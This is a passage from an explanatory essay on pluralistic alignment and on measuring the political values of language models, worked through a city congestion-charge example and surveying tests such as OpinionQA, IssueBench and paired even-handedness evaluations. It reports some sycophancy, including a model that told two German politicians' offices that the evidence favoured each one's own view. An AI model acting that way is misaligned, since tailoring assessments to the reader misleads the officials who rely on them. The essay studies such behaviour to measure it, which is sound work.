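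Sorensen and colleagues' definitions blur this line slightly by counting an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds agree with it. But large majorities can be wrong about traffic, and agreement about a value does not verify it. For a policy brief, it would be safer to use evidence to settle the factual claims and to treat public support only as a sign that a value deserves consideration.

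Somebody must also decide which positions are reasonable. If a "significant" part of the population means at least 10 per cent, the brief leaves out the shopkeepers, although 8 per cent of a city of half a million is 40,000 people. A threshold of 1 per cent would include them, but also some positions that few officials would want to see. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the choice can be subjective or arbitrary, and that a panel of experts would struggle to judge enough questions.

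This is a good reason to be open about who sets the limits, but it doesn't favour a model with a single default answer, because such a model also has limits, and they admit only one position. People can object to an explicit list. LaCroix argues that institutions should give affected communities ways to contest how a system works, and the traders' association could contest a published list of positions much more easily than a reward model.

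### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Even a list of all five positions has to put one of them first and choose a name for the charge, and "price" sounds more acceptable than "tax". Giving every position the same space treats the shopkeepers' 8 per cent like the 40 per cent who put public transport first, while dividing the space by popularity favours the majority, so neither approach is completely neutral.

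Johnson and colleagues compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph, which people can identify and take into account but cannot erase. Similarly, Sorensen and colleagues claim that a pluralistic answer can be fairer, but not that it is completely neutral.

That modest claim is enough for a traffic brief. The developer can vary the order of the positions, describe each in words that its supporters would accept, and ask some of those supporters to check the result. These steps reduce some kinds of favouritism, even if others remain. Perfect neutrality is impossible, but that does not justify opening with a congestion charge every time.

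### Flattery and stereotypes

Steerability can make a brief less diverse if everyone steers the model towards what they already think. A minister who likes congestion charging can ask for the case in its favour and receive an excellent one. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people whose assistants shared their views tended to write more one-sided proposals.

The danger is greatest when the system guesses the user's values and adapts without asking. Wu and Bodhwani treat such personalisation as a separate goal, because predicting what one person likes does not show that a model can represent disagreement among many people. An explicit request at least leaves a record of whose viewpoint the answer reflects. Steerability also lets the minister ask for the best case against her charge, but it doesn't ensure that she will, which is another reason to start with an answer that covers all the positions.

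When the official asks what shopkeepers think, the model may also give her one opinion for all of them. Some might welcome a charge because their delivery vans would arrive on time. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype people, and suggest looking at combinations of attributes in some cases. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that narrower groups often have fewer survey respondents, so a more detailed description may rest on very little evidence.

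It is usually better to ask a model to argue for a value than to speak for a group. The prompt "Make the case for protecting access to small shops" requires no assumption about what every shopkeeper believes. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), offers some evidence for this approach. Grouping people by written descriptions of their values predicted their judgements far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. The official should still talk to some shopkeepers, who may have concerns that no description of their values includes.

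### One well-reasoned set of values

Some people would rather consult an adviser with good judgement than read a list of opinions. A minister with ten minutes may find one recommendation with reasons more useful than five positions. A fixed set of values also makes a model more predictable, and critics can examine those values and argue with them. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the random variation in distributional pluralism is undesirable when people need tight control over a model's behaviour.

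There is also a philosophical case for a single set, since some values may be better than others and careful reasoning might show which. Even pluralists such as Johnson and colleagues don't regard all conflicting values as equal, since some may be more coherent or better suited to the circumstances. Romaniega quotes the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who writes that Kant, Hare and Rawls all believed the right constraints on moral rules would leave only one acceptable answer. If they were right, residents in the traffic case would have reason to accept the same policy even if their priorities were very different.

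Gaus disagrees, arguing that people who apply the same test with different standards and beliefs have no reason to reach the same result, except at a very abstract level. Everyone in the city might agree that the streets should serve all residents fairly and still disagree about the charge. If Gaus is right, a model with one set of values must either remain too abstract to help or take a side that reasonable people reject. Even if he is wrong, somebody still has to know which set is right, so a minister who is uncertain about her values remains uncertain.

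The case for using a single set of values is strongest for deciding which options to exclude. A model can refuse to propose illegal schemes, or ones that would shut disabled people out of the centre, without arguing for them for the sake of balance. Even a pluralistic model needs such commitments, and Sorensen and colleagues list pluralism itself among the values that many societies hold.

Within those limits, a model can still make a recommendation and show which values it depends on. Between the original two options, it can recommend that the minister put charging first if efficiency deserves more than about 57 per cent of the weight, and public transport first otherwise. This takes no longer to read than an ordinary recommendation, and it lets her decide how to weigh the two values. Few officials think of their values in percentages, but "if saving time matters clearly more to you than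 helping people on low incomes" would work nearly as well.

### Many models or local control

With a single pluralistic model, one company still controls the list, so the risk of monoculture remains. One alternative is many models with openly different outlooks, which officials could consult much as they read left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

Consulting several models would spread the power to set defaults more widely, and no single model would have to be fair to everybody. But the number of models matters less than how different they are, and existing models from different companies give rather similar answers. Officials might also read only the answer they agree with. Steering a single model towards several positions would be cheaper, though all the answers would share that model's blind spots.

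Peter and Devlin want communities to have more control over how models behave. They argue that alignment should suit a particular use, leave room for conflicting views and involve the people it affects. They contrast a chatbot that advises voters with one that plays a character in a game to show how much the use matters. Models with openly available parameters make such adaptation partly possible, so a city could work with residents, bus drivers and traders to build its own traffic assistant.

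LaCroix gives another reason to prefer narrower tools. He argues that conflicts of value and imbalances of power grow as models become more general and reach more people. An assistant for one city's traffic has fewer interests to reconcile than a chatbot for the whole world, and residents who dislike its answers know which officials to complain to.

But taking part doesn't guarantee influence. Peter and Devlin warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers collect people's views, or their cheap labour, without giving them any say in the result. In the earlier projects they examined, participants could contribute opinions but had no power over the final model. A small city may also lack the staff to maintain its own system and test it properly.

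A locally controlled tool can also be narrowly aligned. If it reflected only the city's average view, the shopkeepers would be no better off than with a model from California. Drivers from neighbouring towns might be worse off, because they would pay the charge but would have had no say in the tool's design. A local assistant therefore needs Overton coverage as much as a global one does, and its designers need to ask people outside the city what belongs on the list.

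## Measuring a model's values with opinion surveys

A city that wants to know whose views its traffic assistant reflects can start by giving the assistant an opinion poll. Polling organisations already have careful questions about taxes, transport and the environment, along with answers from thousands of people. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with those of the whole public, or of groups such as pensioners or people on low incomes.

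*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that many later survey tests follow. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by Pew Research. Each question comes with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Santurkar and colleagues use a model's "opinions" to mean a reflection of the people who shaped the model.

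### From a poll question to a score

Suppose a poll question is whether residents favour a charge for driving into the city centre at busy hours. The researcher gives the model the question and four lettered options, from A for "strongly oppose" to D for "strongly favour", and ends the prompt with "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researcher can read off the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to 1. If the poll also lets people refuse to answer, the researcher compares refusals separately.

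| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Favour | Strongly favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Random answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The comparison should take the order of the options into account, because "oppose" is a smaller error than "strongly favour" when the public strongly opposes the charge. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that would turn one row of the table into the other, counting one step for each option that an answer moves. When the options form a line, this equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

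- running totals for the public: 0.40, 0.70, 0.90
- running totals for the model: 0.05, 0.20, 0.70
- distance = 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.05

On average, an answer has to move by slightly more than one option. The greatest possible distance with four options is 3, when everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. The score is:

score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1) = 1 − 1.05/3 = 0.65

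A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The model's representativeness is its average score over all the questions, which measures how close its distribution of answers is to a given population's.

This model scores 0.65 even though it favours the charge 80 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of the public opposes it. A model that ignored the question and answered at random would have a distance of 0.50 and a score of 0.83. A model that always answered "strongly oppose", the most common view in the city, would score 0.67. When the public is divided, the formula gives a high score to any model that spreads its answers out, so a high score need not mean that the model represents the public.

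Santurkar and colleagues use the same scores to measure two other properties. The first is steerability, which is how well a model matches a group's answers after being told to respond as a member of that group. They tried three kinds of prompt: an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, a one-line biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they counted whichever prompt worked best. This favors the model, since a user can't tell which prompt works best without already having the group's real answers.

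Consistency is the share of topics on which the model best matches the same group as it does overall. If a model is closest to liberals overall and on 16 of 23 topics, its consistency is 16/23, or about 0.70. Low consistency isn't necessarily a fault, because people's views are often mixed too.

### The early results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change.

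Models that had only been pretrained best matched the opinions of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models that were also trained on human feedback were closer to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, a profile partly like that of the company's raters. No model matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people or frequent attenders of religious services well.

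The feedback also seemed to remove disagreement. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option more than 99 per cent of the probability, and it gave approval of Joe Biden a similarly high probability. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals more than the range of liberal opinion. Telling the models to answer as a particular group moved most models' answers slightly closer to that group's, but the models still matched the groups they had matched badly less well than the others.

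GlobalOpinionQA extended the method to other countries, using Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review that early comparisons with such surveys found models closer to Western values. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

These results are still widely cited, but later work has cast doubt on some of them, including the ranking of groups.

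### Option order and near-random answers

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Every model was biased toward the answer labeled A, whatever that answer was.

The researchers give the example of a question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. When "yes" is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When the researchers swap the answers, so that A means "no", the model still gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 in the first order and 0.16 in the second. The average is 0.52, although most people in the survey answer "no".

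The researchers removed this bias by averaging over different orders of the answers. Models that had only been pretrained then gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options on every question. Models with further training gave answers that varied more from question to question, but these were also closer to random answers than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, yet its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

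The census questions are about facts such as a person's sex, which a model doesn't have, so an even split in its answers reveals little about its values. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, they found a related problem. The models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers.

Suppose, for example, that car commuters answer the question about the charge in the proportions 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, while bus passengers are more divided, at 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. A model that answers at random scores 0.67 for the commuters and 0.95 for the bus passengers. A researcher might conclude that the training data contained a lot of writing by bus passengers, even though the model's answers did not depend on the question.

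This could explain several of the early results. In the OpinionQA polls, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the answers closest to random in their demographic categories, and people over 65 and the widowed give the answers furthest from random in theirs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift towards liberal and wealthy people after training with human feedback could also come from biases in how models respond to the order and labels of the options.

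Santurkar and colleagues had checked for an effect of option order by shuffling the options, and reported that their results held. Shuffling does not help with the ranking of groups, because the ranking's link with evenly divided answers remains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues disagree with them about differences between models, which they found largely disappeared after averaging over the orders. The newest models they tested date from 2024, so the size of the order effect may have changed, but a survey test that uses only one order still can't rule it out.

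### Stating the public's view and choosing an answer

Researchers can also ask a model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared these stated percentages with the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. They used the World Values Survey and three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B), and told each model to answer as a typical member of the public in each of 66 countries and regions.

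The stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on the formula above, and the letter probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80. The most likely answer was about equally accurate with both methods, so the stated percentages scored higher because their spread was closer to that of the human answers. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split, the human answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

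On 37 per cent of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. In the traffic case, a model might correctly estimate that 70 per cent of residents oppose the charge and still answer "favour" when asked to pick a letter. An official trying to anticipate public reaction would want the estimate, while one worried about the model's influence on her brief should look at what it chooses. A single figure for "alignment with the public" could refer to either the model's estimates or its choices.

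High scores for stated percentages can also be misleading. When Liu and colleagues gave OLMo no country to imitate, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, although OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are almost evenly split, so any model that states fairly even percentages will match them. Liu and colleagues do not rule out a real similarity in opinion, but the even split is a simpler explanation.

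They propose combining the two measures in a weighted average. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three sets of survey questions, this raised agreement with the models' actual choices from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent. The share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution rose only from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent. The combination may be useful for simulating a survey, but it is less helpful as a measure of a model's values because it describes neither what the model would state nor how often it would choose each option. Reporting the two measures separately is clearer.

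A third way is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini answered each question twenty times for each demographic group. Twenty answers give a coarse picture. If 5 per cent of a group choose an option, even a model that imitated the group perfectly would miss that option in about 36 per cent of such tests (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

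Models may contain more information about people's opinions than any of these methods reveals. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from the numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. These estimates were 52 to 66 per cent better aligned with human answers than the models' outputs were. The information appeared in the models' middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the final step, which converts the internal numbers into probabilities for the next piece of text.

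They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Altering these features moved the model's answers closer to a group's answers or further from them, which suggests that the model uses the information to some extent. But researchers usually have to train such a probe on real survey answers, and some of the improvement may come from that training. The finding changes little for the official with a deadline, because she sees only the output. It matters more to developers, because it suggests that a model can have information about a group and still imitate that group poorly.

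### Answering as a member of a group

An official who doesn't have time to survey shopkeepers may ask a chatbot to answer as one. Researchers have tested this kind of role-play with recent models, and the results look much better for whole populations than for the groups within them.

In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) used 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. They described each respondent to a model and asked it to predict that person's answers. The commercial models they accessed online were right about 71 per cent of the time on average, and made about 31 per cent fewer errors than someone who always guessed the majority view.

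Adding up the predictions gave an estimate of public support for each policy. The figures below show the typical (median) error in percentage points:

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total, as in the earlier example of the city centre and the suburbs. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on a person's party and used other characteristics much less accurately.

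The draft also claims that models do worse for rarer groups, such as Black Republicans, but its evidence is mixed. The average error of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for Republicans as a whole (30 points). The sample included only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures for that group are uncertain.

The order of the personal details in the prompt also affected the results. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same details for 200 respondents in 100 random orders. Estimated support varied by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question. For allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, it ranged from 21 to 41 per cent. In the draft, they report this test for only that old model, so the figures may not apply to current ones. But a user who tries only one order can't see this variation.

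A model that simulates survey respondents can stereotype them, turning a modest difference between rich and poor into an almost complete division. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares American adults' answers to a December 2025 poll with answers that a model generated from the same people's demographic traits. When asked how often they had found it easy to get the healthcare they needed, 17 per cent of people earning under $50,000 and 10 per cent of those earning over $150,000 chose "sometimes". In the model's answers, everyone in the lower-income group chose "sometimes", and 96 per cent of the higher-income group chose "usually".

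On another question, 43 per cent of people called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in the job market, but the model gave that answer for every respondent. These identical answers would still score about 0.8 by Santurkar and colleagues' formula. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such failures, and its summary does not name the model. The side-by-side figures are still useful because they show kinds of error that an average score would hide.

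Models can also understate differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes tests, including some with OpinionQA, in which a model often gave very similar answers for groups that differ substantially in real life. This may be because models exaggerate differences that people often write about, such as party and income, and miss others, but these studies do not establish that explanation.

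They can also lose the variety within a group. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method that estimates a population's opinions by modelling differences within groups as well as between them. On GlobalOpinionQA, modelling the differences within groups contributed most to the method's accuracy. According to the paper, the method still relies on the model's own assumptions about people and may reproduce stereotypes.

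For the traffic brief, a chatbot playing a shopkeeper can suggest an objection that the official had not considered. But she can't use it to find out how many shopkeepers share the objection, because holding five such conversations is not the same as surveying five shopkeepers.

### How answers go together

A model's answers could closely match the public's on each question and still not reflect how people's opinions on different questions are related. For example, residents who favour a congestion charge may tend to oppose new roads, and an official designing a package of measures needs to know that.

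Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce such patterns, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of imitating a group with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. One was to tell the model which group to represent, and the other was to use a version that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of that group.

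The trained version matched the groups better on individual questions in all but two cases. To test how answers go together, the researchers took each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale. They then calculated, for each pair of questions, how closely the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. This gave one table of correlations for people and one for each version of the model. If a model reproduced the human pattern perfectly, its table would have a correlation of 1 with the human table.

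The result was 0.16 for the model with instructions and 0.09 for the trained version. These poor results did not come from noise in the survey, because two random halves of the real respondents agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999. When the questions were combined into 12 broad topics, the result rose to 0.24 for the model with instructions but fell to about zero for the trained version.

Small errors can have a large effect on this measure. Suppose that average support for the charge is 48, 50 and 52 per cent in three age groups, and support for new roads is 52, 50 and 48. The correlation is −1. If a model gets the charge exactly right but puts support for roads at 48, 50 and 52, it is never more than four points off, yet the correlation between its estimates is +1. So a model can do fairly well on individual questions and still miss the pattern. The test can also penalize small errors too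 heavily when groups hardly differ, as men and women may on many questions.

The evidence comes from one small model and ten groups, and larger models might do better. Still, it shows that good scores on separate questions do not establish that a model understands how a group's opinions relate to each other, so a survey test has to check that understanding directly.

### Forced choices

All of these tests make the model choose from fixed options. When a researcher reads only the probabilities of the answer letters, the model can't say that its answer depends on the bus service, or explain the case for each side. Developers often encourage models not to take sides on contentious issues, but in Santurkar and colleagues' tests refusal rates were as low as 1 or 2 per cent. An assistant that would normally describe both sides of the congestion charge could therefore be recorded as a supporter.

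Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a model's answers to multiple-choice questions match its responses in ordinary use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite 2024 research by Wang and others that found the two may not consistently agree. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (2024), a review of such tests, also warns that different methods may yield different results.

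Multiple-choice answers can still be informative. People's survey answers also differ from how they talk, and pollsters still find surveys useful. But pollsters can compare those answers with how people vote or what they buy. The equivalent for a brainstorming assistant is the list of options it writes for an official, and researchers need separate tests of free text to examine that.

### Running a survey test on the traffic assistant

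A ministry testing its assistant should use the version its officials use, with the IT department's instructions in place, because the developer's results may not apply to that version. It should ask each question in several wordings, with the answer options in different orders, and report how much the answers vary. If support for the charge changes from 30 to 70 per cent when the options are reversed, the average of 50 per cent does not measure the model's opinions.

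The ministry can also compare the model's distance from the public with the distance for random answers:

improvement over random = 1 − (model's distance / random distance) = 1 − 1.05/0.50 = −1.1

Zero means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. The model that scored 0.65 is well below zero on this scale. On questions where the public is almost evenly split, the random distance is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable, so it is better to average the distances over all the questions before dividing.

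The human figures need checking too, because a poll may have reached only a few people in a group, such as shopkeepers. One check, which Williams and colleagues used, is to split a group's respondents in half and compare the two halves' answers. A model can hardly match the group more closely than the halves match each other, and if the halves disagree, the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

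The model may also have been trained on the results of published polls. That matters little for a test of which option it chooses by default, but a model could estimate public opinion well only because its training data included a newspaper article with the result. Recent local questions reduce this risk. A model trained on survey answers needs to be tested on a different survey, because such training works less well outside the survey it used, according to *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026).

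Good survey data are expensive, so a ministry may want to know whether role-play is worth trying before it pays for any. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose quality checks for simulated answers on agree-or-disagree scales at that early stage. Passing these checks would be a reason to compare the simulated answers with those of real people, but it would not replace that comparison.

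With these precautions, a survey test is most useful for comparing versions of the same model. Suppose the ministry asks the same fifty transport questions before and after an update, in shuffled order, and support for charging drivers rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The ministry then has good evidence that the assistant's answers have changed, and a reason to look at recent briefs. Claims about whose values the assistant reflects need more evidence, because survey answers record opinions rather than the values behind them. The questionnaire also lists every option, so the ministry can't use it to find out whether the assistant would have mentioned the local shops unprompted.

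## Measuring values in open-ended answers

When an official asks an assistant for help with congestion, the model writes several paragraphs and chooses which options to name. To measure the values in such answers, a ministry has to decide which requests to send and what to record from the answers. It could record which side an answer takes, whether opposing requests get equally good answers, how many positions appear, or which values the answer appeals to. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

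### Many requests on one issue

One request is a poor test, because an assistant may write a glowing speech about congestion charging but a lukewarm essay on the same topic. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) therefore put each issue into many different requests. They began with 1.77 million opening prompts from real chatbot conversations, picked out about 32,000 on political issues and grouped similar ones to find 212 issues that people ask about. They also collected requests for help with writing and had graduate students replace the topic of each with a blank. This produced 3,916 templates, which keep the original spelling.

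Every issue comes in a neutral version, such as "capitalism", and in versions that add "being good" or "being bad". The number of possible prompts is:

212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models on 636,000 prompts made from 1,000 of the templates. They used one of the ten, Llama 3.1 70B, to label every response as only positive, mostly positive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version got the same label.

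All ten models had a default stance on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had one on 180 of the 212, and 111 of those stances were positive or negative rather than neutral. Some of these are welcome, such as its negative stance on domestic violence. It was neutral on the ethics of abortion but wrote almost entirely positively about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans.

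The 50 per cent rule can miss a slant. If 45 per cent of a model's responses are only positive and another 45 per cent are mostly positive, the model has no default stance by this definition, although nine in ten responses favour the same side. A ministry should therefore look at all the percentages, not just whether one reaches half.

The models also took similar stances to one another. Röttger and colleagues compared each pair on a scale where 0 means two models take each stance equally often and 1 means their stances never overlap. Every pair averaged below 0.03. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the others. On most issues, five offices that each used a different supplier's model would have received much the same slant.

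To see which party's voters the models were closer to, Röttger and colleagues compared the models' responses on 20 of the issues with votes on iSideWith, a website where people record their political positions. For each issue, they subtracted the share of responses against it from the share in favour, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and did the same for voters. On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 away from Republicans. The models differed from Democrats on the death penalty, which the models opposed (about −0.5) while Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04). The website's users choose to take part, and 20 polarising issues are not a representative sample of American politics, so the finding that the models were closer to Democrats is more reliable than the size of the gap.

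The study appeared in April 2026, but Röttger and colleagues tested eight of the models in November 2024 and the other two in July 2025, so the figures are out of date. They designed the method so that others can reuse it with the issues of one country or policy field.

A ministry would also need to change the templates. Someone who asks for a blog post about congestion charging has already chosen the option, so the test can detect a slanted description of the charge, but not that the model left out the local shops. Requests for a brainstorm have to name the problem and let the model propose the options.

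### Requests from opposite sides

A stance scale needs a neutral point, and people disagree about where it lies. Paired requests partly avoid this problem by comparing a model's answers with each other. The tester asks for the best case for a congestion charge and then, in the same words, for the best case against it. Both answers should be one-sided, as requested, but one shouldn't be a confident essay and the other a short list of caveats.

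Anthropic published an even-handedness test of this kind in November 2025. A grader model read each pair of answers and judged whether they were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether either was a refusal. OpenAI's political bias evaluation, published in October 2025, instead varied the wording of the question from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It scored the answers for faults such as covering only one side or amplifying the user's slant.

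In both cases the developer wrote the test, used one of its own models as the main grader, and reported good results for its models. Outsiders can copy the procedure, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the tests, but a buyer should want someone else to repeat them. Both companies have since released newer models, and scores from 2025 don't carry over to them.

Comparing paired requests for positive and negative texts needs care, because the choice of issues can create a gap between the two sides even if the model treats every contested issue fairly. In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when asked to, and consistently negative ones on 197. This gap may not reflect a preference for criticism, since 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideology, and few people would want a model to write cheerfully in favour of those.

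Röttger and colleagues also found that models are harder to steer away from a strong default stance. The more often a model was wholly positive about an issue by default, the less often it was wholly negative when asked to be (a correlation of −0.58). Instead, it tended to give hedged answers. A model that favours charging may therefore give an official a weaker version of the traders' case against a charge.

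Pairs have two other weaknesses. Two equally bad answers count as even-handed, and so do two good essays that both ignore a third position. Five positions on traffic make ten possible pairs, and a test that uses only "for the charge" and "against the charge" would leave out clean air.

Another approach is to let the public judge the political slant of answers. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans of both parties many models' answers to political questions and asked which way each answer leaned. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw most models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant they perceived.

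The advantage of such ratings is that no developer decides what counts as slanted. But readers can mistake an accurate sentence they dislike for a slanted one, or miss the slant in a smooth sentence. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants called deliberately slanted suggestions reasonable and balanced. Readers are also unlikely to notice when an answer leaves out an option. A ministry should report each group's ratings separately, because opposite complaints from drivers and bus passengers would cancel out in an average.

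### Counting the positions covered

For a list of options, the most relevant question is how many of the reasonable positions appear. Suppose that in a second city the five traffic positions have these shares of support:

| Position | Residents who hold it | In the assistant's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Expand public transport | 30% | Yes |
| Charge drivers at peak hours | 25% | Yes |
| Leave driving uncharged and add roads | 20% | No |
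| Cut traffic for clean air and climate | 15% | No |
| Protect access for local shops | 10% | No |

The answer can be scored in two ways:

- coverage of positions = 2/5 = 0.40
- coverage of people = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55

The first figure counts all positions equally. An answer that set out only the last two would also score 0.40, although it would leave out the views of three-quarters of residents. A model can score well on the second figure by repeating popular positions, and could reach 0.90 without mentioning the shops. An answer with public transport, clean air and the shops scores 0.55 for people, the same as the answer in the table, but 0.60 for positions. A ministry needs both figures and the names of the missing positions.

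Both figures depend on how the tester divides up the positions. If the tester splits charging into a cordon charge and a charge per kilometre, and the answer mentions both, coverage of positions rises from 2/5 to 3/6 even though the brief contains no new disagreement. Both figures also count a position as covered whether it gets a fair paragraph or half a sentence, so the tester has to set a minimum for what counts. For example, a shopkeeper would probably not be satisfied with "The shops may complain."

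OvertonBench, a test from late 2025, asked Americans whether models' answers represented their own views, and counted a viewpoint as covered only if the people who held it felt represented. The models fell well short of full coverage. Asking people directly is better than having a researcher guess what would satisfy them, but it costs much more, and it works only for viewpoints that somebody in the sample holds.

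An average over many answers can also hide homogenisation. Two assistants might both cover two of five positions in every answer, a score of 0.40, even though one always gives the same two and the other picks two at random.

The tester should therefore report how many positions appear across a batch of answers as well as how many appear in each.

### Values in use and forced trade-offs

The tests so far use requests that researchers wrote or adapted. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead studied Claude's responses in hundreds of thousands of anonymised conversations with real users. Claude itself identified the values the responses expressed. The most common were those of a good assistant, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, while others depended on the topic. Claude supported users' values far more often than it resisted them.

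Real conversations are the best evidence of what people encounter, but they are hard to compare. If efficiency comes up more often in one department's conversations than in another's, that may be because its officials asked more questions about budgets. It is also hard to tell from a label such as "transparency" whether an answer puts commuters or traders first. Only a company with access to the conversations can study them on a large scale, although a ministry that keeps its own logs could study those of its own staff.

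Testing models on the same forced trade-offs removes the difference in topics. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have generated requests that bring two of a developer's principles for its models into conflict, so that no answer can fully satisfy both. They then looked for requests that models answered differently, because disagreement may mean that the principles don't settle the case. It may also come from differences in training, so someone still has to check the principles.

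A ministry could use the same idea to estimate the weight *w* that an assistant puts on efficiency. Charging scores 8 for efficiency and 4 for equality in the earlier example, and public transport 5 and 8. Replace that last 8 with a number *e* that the tester changes from one request to the next. The assistant should prefer charging whenever

w > (e − 4) / (e − 1)

If the assistant recommends charging when *e* is 6 and public transport when *e* is 7, its weight lies between 0.40 and 0.50. This result is unusually precise, but it comes from an artificial request with the scores written out. The assistant may weigh things differently when the official just asks what to do about the traffic, so the ministry should compare this weight with what the assistant recommends in ordinary briefs.

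### Changing the reader

A model with no fixed slant can still mislead readers by telling them what they seem to want to hear. A tester can measure this sycophancy by changing the apparent reader and keeping the rest of the request the same. If an assistant describes the evidence as favouring a charge in 80 per cent of answers to an official who likes charging, and in 30 per cent of answers to one who dislikes it, the difference is 50 percentage points. The tester should also repeat each request unchanged to see how much the answers vary anyway.

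In the AI regulation test by AlgorithmWatch, the model told the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and that of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, that it favoured caution. Because the two emails also raised different concerns, a full test would need four versions:

| | Worried that large firms will dominate | Worried about the cost of compliance |
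|---|---|---|
| From Esken's office | In the published example | Needed |
| From Merz's office | Needed | In the published example |

If the model's verdict changes with the column, it is adapting to the concern in the email, and if it changes with the row, it is reacting to the name. Neither should alter an assessment of the same evidence. An official can leave a minister's name out of a prompt, but she can hardly ask about a policy without mentioning what worries her.

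AlgorithmWatch says that these tests were small-scale and that the pattern was not universal. In some cases, the model pointed out that the prompt asked it to support a particular presumption. The example shows that the reversal can happen, but a ministry can't use it to estimate how often.

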